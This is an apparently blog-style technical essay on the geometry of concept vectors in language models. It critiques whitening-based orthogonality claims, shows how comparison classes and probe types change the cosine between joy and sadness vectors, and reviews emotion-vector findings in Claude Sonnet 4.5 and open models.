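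According to the critics, the paper's authors had argued by email that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts should make both words more likely. Separability predicts a cosine of zero, but Park found a positive one. That result better fits another defence of the theory, in which joy and sadness share an emotion vector.

### What whitening guarantees

A commenter on the first post suspected that whitening made most of the paper's results trivial, because it nearly maximises orthogonality. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* develops this argument with a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can make the six vectors exactly orthogonal. Subtracting the mean first would give cosines of −0.2, but the conclusion is the same. The critics then invent a hierarchy. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and divide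 the bleggs into a "lant", a "nant" and a "blip". Although these categories are meaningless, they satisfy the paper's theorem about hierarchies.

The post's example needs a small correction because it defines the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c instead of the average. If each letter has length 1, the dot product of the sum with a is 1, but the sum's squared length is 3, so the blegg vector is not orthogonal to the difference between lant and blegg. With the average, (a + b + c)/3, both numbers are 1/3 and the vectors are orthogonal. Park and colleagues' rule for setting the length of a vector requires the average, so the correction doesn't change the critics' conclusion.

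Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its token vectors orthogonal. The critics argue that the vectors will still be almost orthogonal, as random vectors usually are. The cosine between two random vectors in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is about 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions. But a trained model's vectors are not random, so this does not show that whitening makes them almost orthogonal.

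The gap can be closed without assuming anything about randomness. Let *g*(*y*) be the whitened vector of token *y*. Whitening gives the vectors a variance of 1 in every direction and removes all correlations between coordinates. In other words, the average of *g*(*y*)*g*(*y*)ᵀ over the vocabulary is the identity matrix *I*. For the vector *a* of any one token, it follows that

average of (*a* · *g*(*y*))² over all *y* = *a*ᵀ*I a* = |*a*|²

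The mean squared dot product of a token with the whole vocabulary therefore equals the token's own squared length. The average squared length is *d*, because each of the *d* coordinates has a variance of 1. If every token had exactly this length, dividing by the lengths would give a mean squared cosine of

*d* / (*d* × *d*) = 1/*d*

A typical cosine is then 1/√*d*, the same as for random vectors. This is only approximate for Gemma because real lengths vary, but it holds for vectors from a trained model, an untrained one or a random shuffle. Whitening makes a typical pair of words nearly orthogonal, so finding such a pair is not evidence of what the model has learned.

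Whitening fixes only the average squared cosine, though. If all tokens have the same length, the squared cosines between one token and the whole vocabulary add up to 256,000 / 2,048, or about 125. A token could reach that total with a cosine of about 0.022 with every token, or with a cosine of 0.5 with five hundred related words and almost zero with the rest. Whitening allows both, so a large positive or negative cosine between two particular words is still informative.

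Whitening can also leave opposite directions opposite. For example, a vocabulary of four words at (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2) is already white, because its mean is zero and its coordinates are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Yet every word has an exact opposite. Whitening therefore did not guarantee the result for joy and sadness. If their words in Gemma had been in exactly opposite directions from the vocabulary's average, the cosine would still have been −1 after whitening.

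### Why nonsense looks like a category

Suppose "random 1" consists of a hundred whitened vectors that are orthogonal to one another. Their average has a squared length of 2,048 / 100, or about 20.5, so its length is about 4.5. The hundred words therefore have a mean projection of about 4.5 along the direction of their average. The whole vocabulary has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along every direction, so the words of this meaningless category lie, on average, about 4.5 standard deviations from the vocabulary's mean in that direction.

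This happens because, in 2,048 dimensions, some direction almost always picks out a given set of a hundred words, whatever they mean. That direction will not pick out a new word, because the category has no property that a new word could share. The held-back words in Park and colleagues' WordNet experiment, which scored close to 1 only with unshuffled vectors, are therefore much better evidence for meaningful categories than any of the disputed pictures.

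The simplices are even easier to explain, because any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and any four that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. The critics add that a random vector will almost never fall inside the shape formed by other vectors unless there are extremely many of them. Showing that four kinds of animal form a tetrahedron therefore establishes very little.

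Park replied that the theory makes a stronger prediction, that the words of each category gather at their own corner, though he conceded that in practice they are slightly dispersed. But nonsense words also gather at a corner that was computed from them, so this prediction would also need to be tested on words left out of the calculation.

The size of a simplex may be more informative than its shape. A commenter worried that ChatGPT's nonsense lists were not truly random, and repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's own vocabulary. These sets also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This would be expected if animal words have something in common. Averaging largely cancels the differences between vectors but keeps what they share, so the average of unrelated vectors is short.

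### The controls in the revised paper

Park agreed that the original experiments did not have enough baselines, and the revised paper includes several. These baselines test the prediction that a parent concept's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. For example, the vector for animal should be orthogonal to (mammal − animal).

In one control, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen feature. The cosines were then far from zero. They take this as evidence that the right angles are not just a product of high-dimensional space, and the algebra from the critics' caption shows why. Suppose that a random parent *p* is orthogonal to the child *z*, as unrelated vectors nearly are. Then

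*p* · (*z* − *p*) = 0 − |*p*|²

If all concept vectors were orthogonal to one another, the predicted right angles would be absent. For parent and child vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's would be −0.707. The prediction holds only if the child's vector is the parent's vector plus something perpendicular to it.

In another control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "sandwich". This makes the categories random but keeps every child's words a subset of its parent's. The right angles remained, which supports the critics. The paper explains why in an appendix. If a parent has *N* words with orthogonal vectors of squared length *D*, the average of those vectors has a squared length of *D*/*N*. The dot product between this average and the average of any subset of the words is also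 *D*/*N*. The parent's average is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the two averages, whatever the words mean. The same argument explains the critics' results with bleggs and nonsense words.

To remove this effect, Park and colleagues used only 70% of the words for each category and drew the samples independently. A child's sample was then no longer a subset of its parent's:

| | All words | Independent 70% samples |
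|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Shuffled vectors | Close to 0 | Around −0.2 |

Simple arithmetic reproduces the value in the bottom right corner. If a parent has 100 words and a child has 50 of them, all with orthogonal vectors, the samples contain 70 and 35 words and share about 24.5. The dot product of the two averages is still *D*/100, but the parent's squared length rises to *D*/70. The cosine between the parent and the difference is then −0.24.

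The original vectors avoid this shift because the words in a real category resemble one another, so an average over 70% of the animals is close to an average over all of them. The split therefore shows that Gemma's real categories behave differently from invented ones, but it is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of the right angles. If animal words share one component and mammal words add another unrelated to it, the two components will be almost orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions whether or not causal separability plays a role.

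None of these controls tests joy and sadness, which are siblings in a hierarchy rather than parent and child. The useful comparison for siblings is the paper's map of cosines between all pairs of WordNet features. Siblings had clearly positive cosines with the original vectors but were nearly orthogonal when the vectors were shuffled. In a whitened space, departures from a right angle carry information about meaning, and the cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness is such a departure.

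One of the critics wrote in a comment that the new shuffling controls were much better, but that they were still concerned about steering.

### How large is 0.22?

For random directions, 0.2246 would be about ten standard deviations from zero, so two unrelated lists of words would almost never produce it. The critics' explanation, that almost everything is orthogonal by default, predicts a value of around 0.02 in size.

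However, random directions are a poor baseline for two emotions. The words on both lists are mostly abstract nouns about feelings, and many are fairly literary. These similarities could produce a cosine of 0.22 even if Gemma represented joy and sadness as opposites within the range of emotions. Other pairs of emotions, such as joy and anger or sadness and fear, would be a better baseline, but Park gave no figures for them.

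How much the answer depends on the other pairs can be seen by imagining six emotion vectors of equal length. Let joy and sadness have a cosine of 0.22, let all other pairs share some other value, and subtract the average of the six from each vector:

| Cosine of every other pair | Joy and sadness after subtracting the average emotion |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.22 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.58 |

In the top row, joy and sadness are closer to each other than to the remaining emotions. In the middle row, they are no more opposed than any other two emotions, since six equally related vectors always have pairwise cosines of −0.2 after centring. In the bottom row, they stand out as opposites. Park's cosine of 0.22 is compatible with all three rows. The psychological circumplex predicts opposite directions only after the average emotion is subtracted. Park's calculation subtracted the average token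 instead, so it did not test that prediction.

The word lists add uncertainty because some of them share words. "Displeasure" and "disdain", for example, appear under both anger and disgust. If the word vectors are orthogonal, two lists of equal size that share a fraction *f* of their words have a cosine of *f*, even after shuffling. A fair comparison between pairs of emotions would therefore have to remove shared words first. The examples the posts print for joy and sadness don't overlap, and the full lists would need to share about 22% of their words for overlap alone to explain Park's figure.

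Some of the words are also odd examples of their categories. Nostalgia is often pleasant, and relief usually follows something unpleasant. Including these words could bring the joy and sadness vectors closer together.

The calculation may also have used fewer words than the emotion lists contain. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method only handles concepts that correspond to a single token, and rare words on the lists, such as "prudishness" and "enthrallment", may take several tokens in Gemma. Park and colleagues reported a single value without a margin of error, so it is unclear how much the cosine would change with a different selection of words.

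A better version of the test would use word lists that don't overlap, compute the cosines for all fifteen pairs of the six emotions, and repeat this on random subsets of each list. It would also score held-out joy words on the sadness vector, along with anger words and neutral words such as "table". If the joy words scored clearly lower than both other groups, the model would show some of the opposition the critics expected.

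### Later tests of the hierarchy

The revised paper repeats the WordNet experiments on LLaMA-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta, with largely similar results. This extends the evidence on hierarchies beyond Gemma-2B, but not the comparison of joy and sadness.

In 2026, Nava and Wyart took a position between the two sides. They describe the hierarchical geometry as "real and robust", rejecting the critics' claim that it is a trivial product of whitening and high dimensions. But their derivation of it from word counts doesn't require concept directions to be exactly orthogonal. On their account, the geometry of a hierarchy can be meaningful even when its angles are only roughly 90 degrees, and a right angle alone doesn't show that a model has learned the hierarchy.

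*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* examines the question in the layers before the last one. It also covers names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player. Studying more than single tokens matters for emotions too, because a story can express sadness without using any word on the critics' list.

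## How linear probes treat concepts that exclude each other

Changing only the comparison class, the texts that count as "without the concept", can make the joy and sadness vectors orthogonal, mostly opposite or exactly opposite. The method of comparison can also change the angle.

### The same two emotions at four angles

Suppose that a model's average activation is 0 on neutral text, and that its averages on joyful and sad texts are

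joy = *e* + *v* + *j*,  sadness = *e* − *v* + *s*

Here *e* is what the two share as emotions, *v* is valence, *j* is what is specific to joy (laughter and celebration, say) and *s* is what is specific to sadness (tears and loss). All four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Subtracting the average of the comparison class then gives these vectors:

| Comparison class | Joy vector | Sadness vector | Cosine |
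|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | *e* + *v* + *j* | *e* − *v* + *s* | 0 |
| Many other emotions | *v* + *j* | −*v* + *s* | −0.5 |
| The average of the other two classes | 0.5*e* + 1.5*v* + *j* − 0.5*s* | 0.5*e* − 1.5*v* − 0.5*j* + *s* | −0.8 |
| The opposite alone | 2*v* + *j* − *s* | −2*v* − *j* + *s* | −1 |

The second row assumes that the other emotions have only *e* in common, so their average is close to *e*. The classes in the third row are joy, sadness and neutral text.

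The cosine in the top row is 0 because the shared *e* adds 1 to the dot product and the opposed valences subtract 1. The cosine would also be 0 if joy and sadness had nothing in common and no opposition, since their vectors would be just *j* and *s*. A second comparison class can separate these cases. In the example, subtracting the average of many other emotions removes *e* and moves the cosine to −0.5. If emotions had no shared component, that average would be close to zero and the cosine would stay near 0.

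The −0.8 needs no opposition at all. Suppose that a share *q* of the comparison texts for each emotion express the other one, and that the rest are neutral. The vectors are then joy − *q* × sadness and sadness − *q* × joy. Since joy and sadness are orthogonal and equally long in the example, the cosine is

−2*q* / (1 + *q*²)

This is 0 for *q* = 0, about −0.2 for *q* = 0.1, −0.8 for *q* = 0.5 and −1 for *q* = 1. Neither *e* nor *v* appears in the formula, so it applies to any two orthogonal vectors of equal length. Sadness and plate tectonics would also reach −0.8 if half of the comparison texts for each were about the other.

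### Comparison classes in practice

Published vectors use a range of comparison classes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes that each learn from 243 texts expressing a concept and 243 neutral ones. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses two comparison classes for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. For concrete nouns such as "dust", the comparison class is 50 other words, including "jackets" and "gondolas". For abstract concepts such as betrayal, it is 20 sentences that express a contrasting concept. A cosine between the vectors for dust and betrayal would therefore be hard to interpret, because the first vector is defined relative to ordinary words and the second relative to a contrasting concept.

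*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) computes vectors between pairs of handwritten digits and describes each vector as encoding how to turn the negative digit into the positive one. Similarly, a joy vector computed against sadness alone encodes how to turn a sad text into a joyful one, so it leaves out *e*, which both texts have.

Such vectors can work well for steering. Scherbakov and colleagues added their concept-antagonist vectors to move a model towards the concept and subtracted them to move it towards the antagonist. A language model then graded the output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the intended pole, stayed on topic and read fluently. At the best settings, the combined score over both directions averaged 1.18 to 1.27, depending on the model. In one example, adding the vector for hardiness against helplessness produced a post saying that anyone can escape their circumstances,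 and subtracting it produced one saying that people are stuck in them.

This success does not show that the two poles are opposite vectors. In the example, 2*v* + *j* − *s* is the difference between the average joyful and sad activations, so subtracting it from the joyful average gives exactly the sad one. This works for any two averages, whatever the angle between them.

The comparison class also affects concept vectors in image models. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared vectors for the same 32 visual concepts learned from two collections of photographs. Both sets predicted the concepts well, but the two vectors for a given concept were not very similar. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found in a case study on skin cancer that the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a vector meant. It recommends checking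 whether related concepts have the expected similarities before interpreting any single vector.

### What centring does to a set of emotions

Comparing each emotion with the average of all the others is the same as centring. Let *x* be one of *K* class averages and *m* the mean of all *K*. Then

*x* − (average of the other *K* − 1) = *K* / (*K* − 1) × (*x* − *m*)

The two vectors differ only in length, so their angles are identical.

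The earlier figure of −0.2 for six equally related emotions is one case of a general rule. Take *K* vectors with the same squared length *L* and the same dot product *p* between every pair. The squared length of their mean, and the dot product of the mean with any one of the vectors, are both

|*m*|² = (*L* + (*K* − 1)*p*) / *K*

After subtracting the mean, each pair has a dot product of *p* − |*m*|² = −(*L* − *p*)/*K*, and each vector has a squared length of *L* − |*m*|² = (*K* − 1)(*L* − *p*)/*K*. Dividing the first by the second gives

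cosine = −1 / (*K* − 1)

The original dot product *p* cancels out, so equally spaced emotions end up at the same angle whether they started almost parallel or at right angles.

In the example, joy and sadness are not equally spaced with the other emotions because their valences are opposed. The last column below shows the result of adding more emotions, each made up of *e* and two unit vectors of its own, and then centring the whole set.

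| Number of emotions | Equally spaced | Joy and sadness in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −0.2 | −0.54 |
| 171 | −0.006 | −0.50 |

A 2026 set of centred emotion vectors covers 171 emotions. With that many, the baseline cosine is practically zero, so a cosine of −0.5 is clear evidence that two emotions are opposed within the set.

The choice of emotions matters as well as their number. Lists of emotions often include more unpleasant than pleasant ones. If three quarters of a large set had a valence of −*v* and one quarter +*v*, the mean would be close to *e* − 0.5*v*. Subtracting this mean would leave joy with 1.5*v* + *j* and sadness with −0.5*v* + *s*, and their cosine would be −0.37 instead of −0.5.

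### Probes that take variation into account

A difference of means depends only on the averages. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how much texts of the same class vary. Its weight vector is

*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the averages with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which texts vary a lot for other reasons. If they vary equally in all directions, LDA gives the same direction as the difference of means.

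The cosine in the comparison with neutral text was 0, but it changes if texts in each class differ widely in how emotional they are. If the variance along *e* is 4 and the variance in every other direction is 1, LDA divides the weight on *e* by four. The joy probe becomes 0.25*e* + *v* + *j* and the sadness probe becomes 0.25*e* − *v* + *s*, so their cosine is −0.45. If the variance is 4 along the valence direction *v* instead, the cosine is +0.45. The average activations and the comparison class are the same in both cases.

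Logistic regression, the most common kind of linear probe, estimates the probability of a label directly:

P(concept | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make the correct labels as probable as possible. If the only labels are joy and sadness, a probe for one also identifies the other. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of *w*, so the two probes have a cosine of −1, as the two differences of means do.

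With more than two classes, one can train either a separate probe for each class against all the rest or a single softmax classifier, which has a weight vector for every class and gives class *k* a probability proportional to e^(*w*ₖ · *x* + *b*ₖ). Adding the same vector to all the weight vectors changes no probability, as with a language model's unembedding vectors, so the angle between the joy and sadness weights depends on a convention. Suppose texts vary equally in every direction around the averages in the example. If the weights for neutral text are fixed at zero, the best weights for joy and sadness point along *e* + *v* + *j* and *e* − *v* + *s*, and their cosine is 0. If training instead includes a slight penalty on large weights, as is common in practice, the three weight vectors add up to zero and the cosine is −0.8, although the classifier's probabilities are practically the same.

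### The absence of joy as evidence of sadness

A sadness probe trained with joyful and neutral texts as negative examples can use signs of joy as evidence against sadness. How much it does so depends on how noisy the activations are.

Take equal numbers of joyful, sad and neutral texts, with random variation of variance *σ*² in every direction. The "not sad" class contains both joyful and neutral texts, which adds 0.5 to the average within-class variance along the joy direction. The difference of means is sadness − 0.5 × joy. LDA divides its joy part by *σ*² + 0.5 and its sadness part by *σ*², so the probe points along

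sadness − *t* × joy,  where *t* = 0.5*σ*² / (*σ*² + 0.5)

The joy probe has the same form with the emotions exchanged, so the cosine between them is −2*t*/(1 + *t*²).

| Variance of the noise | *t* | Cosine between the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.60 |
| 10 | 0.48 | −0.78 |

With almost no noise, a linear probe for sadness can recognise sad texts from sadness alone. It gives joyful and neutral texts the same score because both are labelled "not sad", so its direction is at a right angle to joy. With more noise, every cue is less reliable, so a sign of joy becomes useful evidence that a text is not sad.

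When the noise has a variance of 1, the sadness probe is 0.67*e* − 1.33*v* + *s* − 0.33*j*. The weight on *j* is negative because half of the "not sad" texts contain *j*, so its absence makes sadness more likely. Sad and neutral texts don't differ in *j*, since both lack it. Logistic regression can also reduce its loss by giving *j* a negative weight, although its weights have no equally simple formula.

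The choice affects how a probe scores mixed feelings. Suppose the two valences in a bittersweet text cancel, leaving the activation *e* + *j* + *s*. The table shows the text's score on three sadness probes, with no constant added.

| Text | Trained against neutral text | Trained against joy and neutral text | Trained against joy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bittersweet | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
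| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joyful | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The first and last columns use differences of means, and the middle one uses LDA with a noise variance of 1. The probe trained against joy alone does not distinguish the graduation speech from a neutral text. The probe trained against neutral text does, but it gives joyful and neutral texts the same score.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same effect in image classifiers. They computed concept vectors, often called concept activation vectors in image research, for 40 attributes in a collection of celebrity photographs. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "mustache", had similar vectors, while attributes that rarely occur together, such as "mustache" and "makeup", had vectors pointing in opposite directions. Erogullari and colleagues also traced the scores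 for "blond hair" and "necktie" back to the pixels, and found that the image region showing one concept lowered the score for the other. This happened because few people in the photographs had both, even though blond hair and neckties are not opposites in meaning.

Those vectors were differences of means, so the problem extends beyond trained classifiers. Park and colleagues see the same risk in language models. If French texts are mostly about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness, but a direction computed from word pairs such as "king" and "roi" would not. Joy and sadness words have no such clean pairs with neutral words, as the attempt to add joy to "table" showed.

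### Filters and patterns

The weights that best detect a concept can differ from the change that the concept makes to an activation. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the weights a filter and the change a pattern in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were writing about brain recordings, where a surgeon who mistook a filter for a pattern might cut in the wrong place.

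In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). But the signal changes only the first sensor's reading, so its pattern is (1, 0). The filter gives the second sensor a large weight even though that sensor records none of the signal.

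A filter *w* for a single signal can be converted into its pattern *a* using the covariance matrix of the recordings:

*a* ∝ Σₓ*w*

If the signal has variance *S* and the heartbeat has variance *D*, the two rows of Σₓ are (*S* + *D*, *D*) and (*D*, *D*). Multiplying Σₓ by the filter (1, −1) gives (*S*, 0), which is the pattern. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the sensors are uncorrelated and vary equally, but real recordings rarely meet these conditions.

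For joy and sadness, the difference can reverse the sign of the cosine. The opening section's first pair of vectors put joy at (1, 2) and sadness at (−1, 2), with a cosine of 0.6. Treat these as patterns, and suppose that a text can contain any mixture of the two. A filter that measures joy without responding to sadness must have a dot product of zero with (−1, 2), so it points along (2, 1). The sadness filter points along (−2, 1) for the same reason. The cosine between the filters is

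(−4 + 1) / 5 = −0.6

In two dimensions, the cosine between the filters for two concepts is always the negative of the cosine between their patterns. The closer the patterns are, the more of the other concept's pattern each filter has to subtract. A researcher who compares patterns could therefore report that joy and sadness are close in this model, while one who compares filters could report that they are opposed, and both would have computed their vectors correctly.

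In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether a trained classifier's weights or their estimate of the pattern came closer to a known concept direction. With yes-or-no labels, their estimate is the difference of means. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and changed single body parts on computer-generated birds. Each image then existed with and without the concept, so the change in activation gave the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the trained weights were, but the weights were better at telling the two groups of images apart.

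The difference of means is therefore better for measuring angles, but only when other concepts are not correlated with the label. When joyful texts make up half of the comparison class, the difference of means for sadness contains −0.5 × joy, whereas LDA reduces this to −0.33 × joy at a noise variance of 1. A difference of means against neutral text avoids both problems, but it keeps whatever all emotional texts have in common.

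### Making correlated vectors orthogonal

Erogullari and colleagues' remedy for correlated vectors is to make them orthogonal. They start from the ordinary concept vectors and adjust them to minimise

(error in fitting the concepts) + *α* × ‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

The rows of *C* are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so *CC*ᵀ contains all their cosines. The second term adds up the squared cosines between different concepts, so it penalizes a cosine of −0.8 as much as one of 0.8. The number *α* sets the weight of orthogonality relative to accuracy.

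After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were almost orthogonal. On average, they detected their concepts nearly as well as before, though detection improved for "pale skin" and worsened for "young". Very large values of *α* made detection much worse overall.

The adjusted vectors were also better for steering. When Erogullari and colleagues added the original "necktie" vector to portraits in an image generator, mustaches and eyeglasses appeared too. The orthogonal vector added the necktie with much less effect on these other features. They also trained a classifier to rely on timestamps by adding them to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. White boxes often accompanied the timestamps. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations made the classifier less accurate on photographs without timestamps, while removing the orthogonal one left it accurate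 on photographs with and without them.

In these cases, the correlations were accidents of the data. With joy and sadness, orthogonalising can remove an accident or a real difference in meaning, depending on the comparison class:

- *Against joy and neutral text (−0.8).* The vectors are joy − 0.5 × sadness and sadness − 0.5 × joy. Rotating both by the same amount until they are at right angles gives back the directions of joy and sadness against neutral text, so it removes only the effect of the comparison class.
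- *Against many other emotions (−0.5).* The vectors are *v* + *j* and −*v* + *s*. Subtracting from the joy vector its projection onto the sadness vector leaves 0.5*v* + *j* + 0.5*s*. Half of the valence is gone, and the joy vector now contains some of what is specific to sadness, so steering with it would add a little of the tears and loss.
- *Against the opposite alone (−1).* Subtracting the projection leaves nothing, because each vector is just the negative of the other.

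When the comparison class is neutral text, the cosine is already 0 and the method has nothing to correct. Erogullari and colleagues treat a cosine near 0 as a sign of independence, but here joy and sadness still share *e* and have exactly opposite valences. Their method allows a smaller penalty for chosen pairs, so one could exempt joy and sadness while separating the rest.

### Why one axis can need two latents

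Sparse autoencoders find directions in a model without labelled examples, so they have no comparison class. They approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The weight on each direction is called its latent. In most versions latents cannot be negative, which causes a different problem for opposites, because the autoencoder cannot represent sadness as a negative amount of a joy direction.

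In the example, joyful text contains +*v* and sad text contains −*v*. A latent with the direction *v* can supply +*v* but not −*v*, because its activation can't be negative. The dictionary therefore needs another latent with the direction −*v*. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that the rule against negative values either splits such an axis into two latents or loses one side of it. The two latents' directions have a cosine of −1, but they are two halves of a single valence axis. The model need not store joy and sadness as exact opposites, since *e*, *j* and *s* have their own latents.

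*AbsTopK* removes the restriction by keeping the latents with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, take a different approach. Each of their latents is zero within a learned range around zero and can become positive or negative outside it. If a fraction *p* of all features come in exactly opposite pairs, a dictionary of *H* latents can shrink to

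*H*(1 − *p*/2)

Each signed latent needs a few extra parameters, but in a model with 2,048 dimensions, signed latents save more parameters than they add once about 0.3% of features are paired.

Wieciech and colleagues tested the method at three places in the middle of two small language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They compared a signed dictionary of 16,384 latents with an ordinary one of 32,768, at an average of 64 active latents per token. The smaller dictionary reconstructed the activations about equally well, with the share of variance explained differing by −0.008 to +0.022. Its proportion of latents that never became active was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in all six tests. Some of that difference comes from the smaller size, but the signed dictionary still had fewer inactive latents than an ordinary one of the same size in five of the six tests. A full-sized signed dictionary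 failed badly at one location in SmolLM3-3B until they changed the training settings.

The two sides of a latent may represent features that are not opposites in meaning, because sharing a latent saves space. Putting two mutually exclusive features with a cosine of *c* (zero or negative) on one axis loses a fraction (1 + *c*)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites and half for orthogonal features, and it would be a quarter for joy and sadness if their cosine were −0.5. When latents are scarce, training may pair even unrelated features despite this loss.

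Wieciech and colleagues found that judges who did not know which method had produced each latent could rarely name an opposition between a signed latent's two sides. For example, one latent responded to the name "Parent Revolution" on one side and to media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. The judges could name an opposition just as rarely for pairs of ordinary latents with nearly opposite directions. Changing a signed latent's value did steer the model's behaviour in both directions, while changing the values of the paired ordinary latents did not. So a single axis can control a model's behaviour in two directions even when its ends are not opposites like joy and sadness.

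## Joy and sadness vectors measured in recent language models

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative cosine between the vectors for joy and sadness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cosine was measured after subtracting the average of 171 emotions, which removes what emotions have in common and so makes opposites look more opposed. Later studies found a similar arrangement of emotions in open models, but most of their measurements don't depend on which average is subtracted, so they are little help in determining the angle between joy and sadness relative to neutral text.

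### How Anthropic measured 171 emotions

For each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They then ran the model on each story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. An emotion's vector is the average over its own stories minus the average across all emotions. The sadness vector therefore represents how sad stories differ from the average emotional story, not from neutral text.

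A further step removes patterns unrelated to emotion. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Sofroniew and colleagues ran PCA on activations from emotionally neutral transcripts and took the leading components that together explained half the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along these components. They report that their qualitative findings also hold without this step. Unless they state otherwise, their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

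Similar emotions, such as joy and excitement or sadness and grief, were close together. Joy and sadness had a negative cosine, as Sofroniew and colleagues expected for emotions of opposite valence. They report the sign but not the number, and show all the cosines in a colour-coded grid. With 171 emotions, centring alone leaves equally spaced vectors almost at right angles, so a clearly negative cosine means joy and sadness are more opposed than two typical emotions on the list.

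Sofroniew and colleagues also ran PCA on the emotion vectors. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an older psychological study, positions on the first component correlated at 0.81 with the valence ratings. Positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with the ratings of arousal, which the circumplex calls activation. The first component runs from joy and optimism at one end to fear and panic at the other, so sadness is not the emotion furthest from joy along it.

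These percentages allow a rough estimate of the missing cosine between joy and sadness. The estimate assumes that each vector has the average share of its squared length, 26%, along the first component, with opposite signs. If the rest of the two vectors is unrelated, their cosine is −0.26, an angle of 105 degrees. If they also have opposite signs on the second component, with the average share of 15%, the cosine is −0.41, or 114 degrees. Joy is close to one end of the valence axis, so its share may be well above average, and the remaining components could raise or lower the cosine. Still, a model can have a strong valence axis even if its joy and sadness vectors are closer to a right angle than to opposite directions.

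Using a difference of means rather than a trained classifier also mattered. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues, including some in which the speaker hides a feeling. It identified openly expressed emotions correctly 71% of the time, against 7% by chance. But the passages it scored highest in a large collection of ordinary documents had little emotional content. Cosines between the weights of such a classifier would be hard to interpret as angles between emotions.

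### What the vectors do to the next word

Multiplying an emotion vector by the unembedding vectors roughly estimates how much the emotion vector raises or lowers each token's logit. The estimate is rough because it skips the remaining layers. Unlike a cosine between two words, the ranking of the tokens does not depend on a choice of inner product. The examples below come from the five tokens that each vector raised most and the five it lowered most.

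| Vector | Raised most | Lowered most |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | "excited", "excitement", "exciting" | "anger", "angry", "silence" |
| Sad | "grief", "tears", "lonely" | "excited", "excitement", "!" |
| Angry | "anger", "rage", "fury" | "exciting", "adventure" |
| Calm | "relax", "thought", "enjoyed" | "desperate", a swear word |
| Desperate | "desperate", "urgent", "bankrupt" | "pleased", "amusing", "enjoyed" |

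If the happy and sad vectors were exact opposites, the words that each raises most would be the words that the other lowers most. The sad vector does lower "excited" and "excitement", which are among the happy vector's top words. But the happy vector most strongly lowers words about anger, and the five words it lowers most include none for grief or crying, though it may lower those less strongly. The cosine between the two vectors therefore cannot be exactly −1, but it could still be strongly negative. The sad vector also lowers exclamation marks, so part of its opposition to happiness may concern arousal rather than valence.

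This pattern has not clearly appeared in another model. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the calculation on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The happy vector again raised "excited", "joy" and "happiness", and the sad vector raised "loneliness" and "sadness". But the words they lowered, such as "loyal" and "politely" for the happy vector, were mostly unrelated to emotion. Hollowell does not interpret these lists row by row.

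### Negated emotions and emotions of different people

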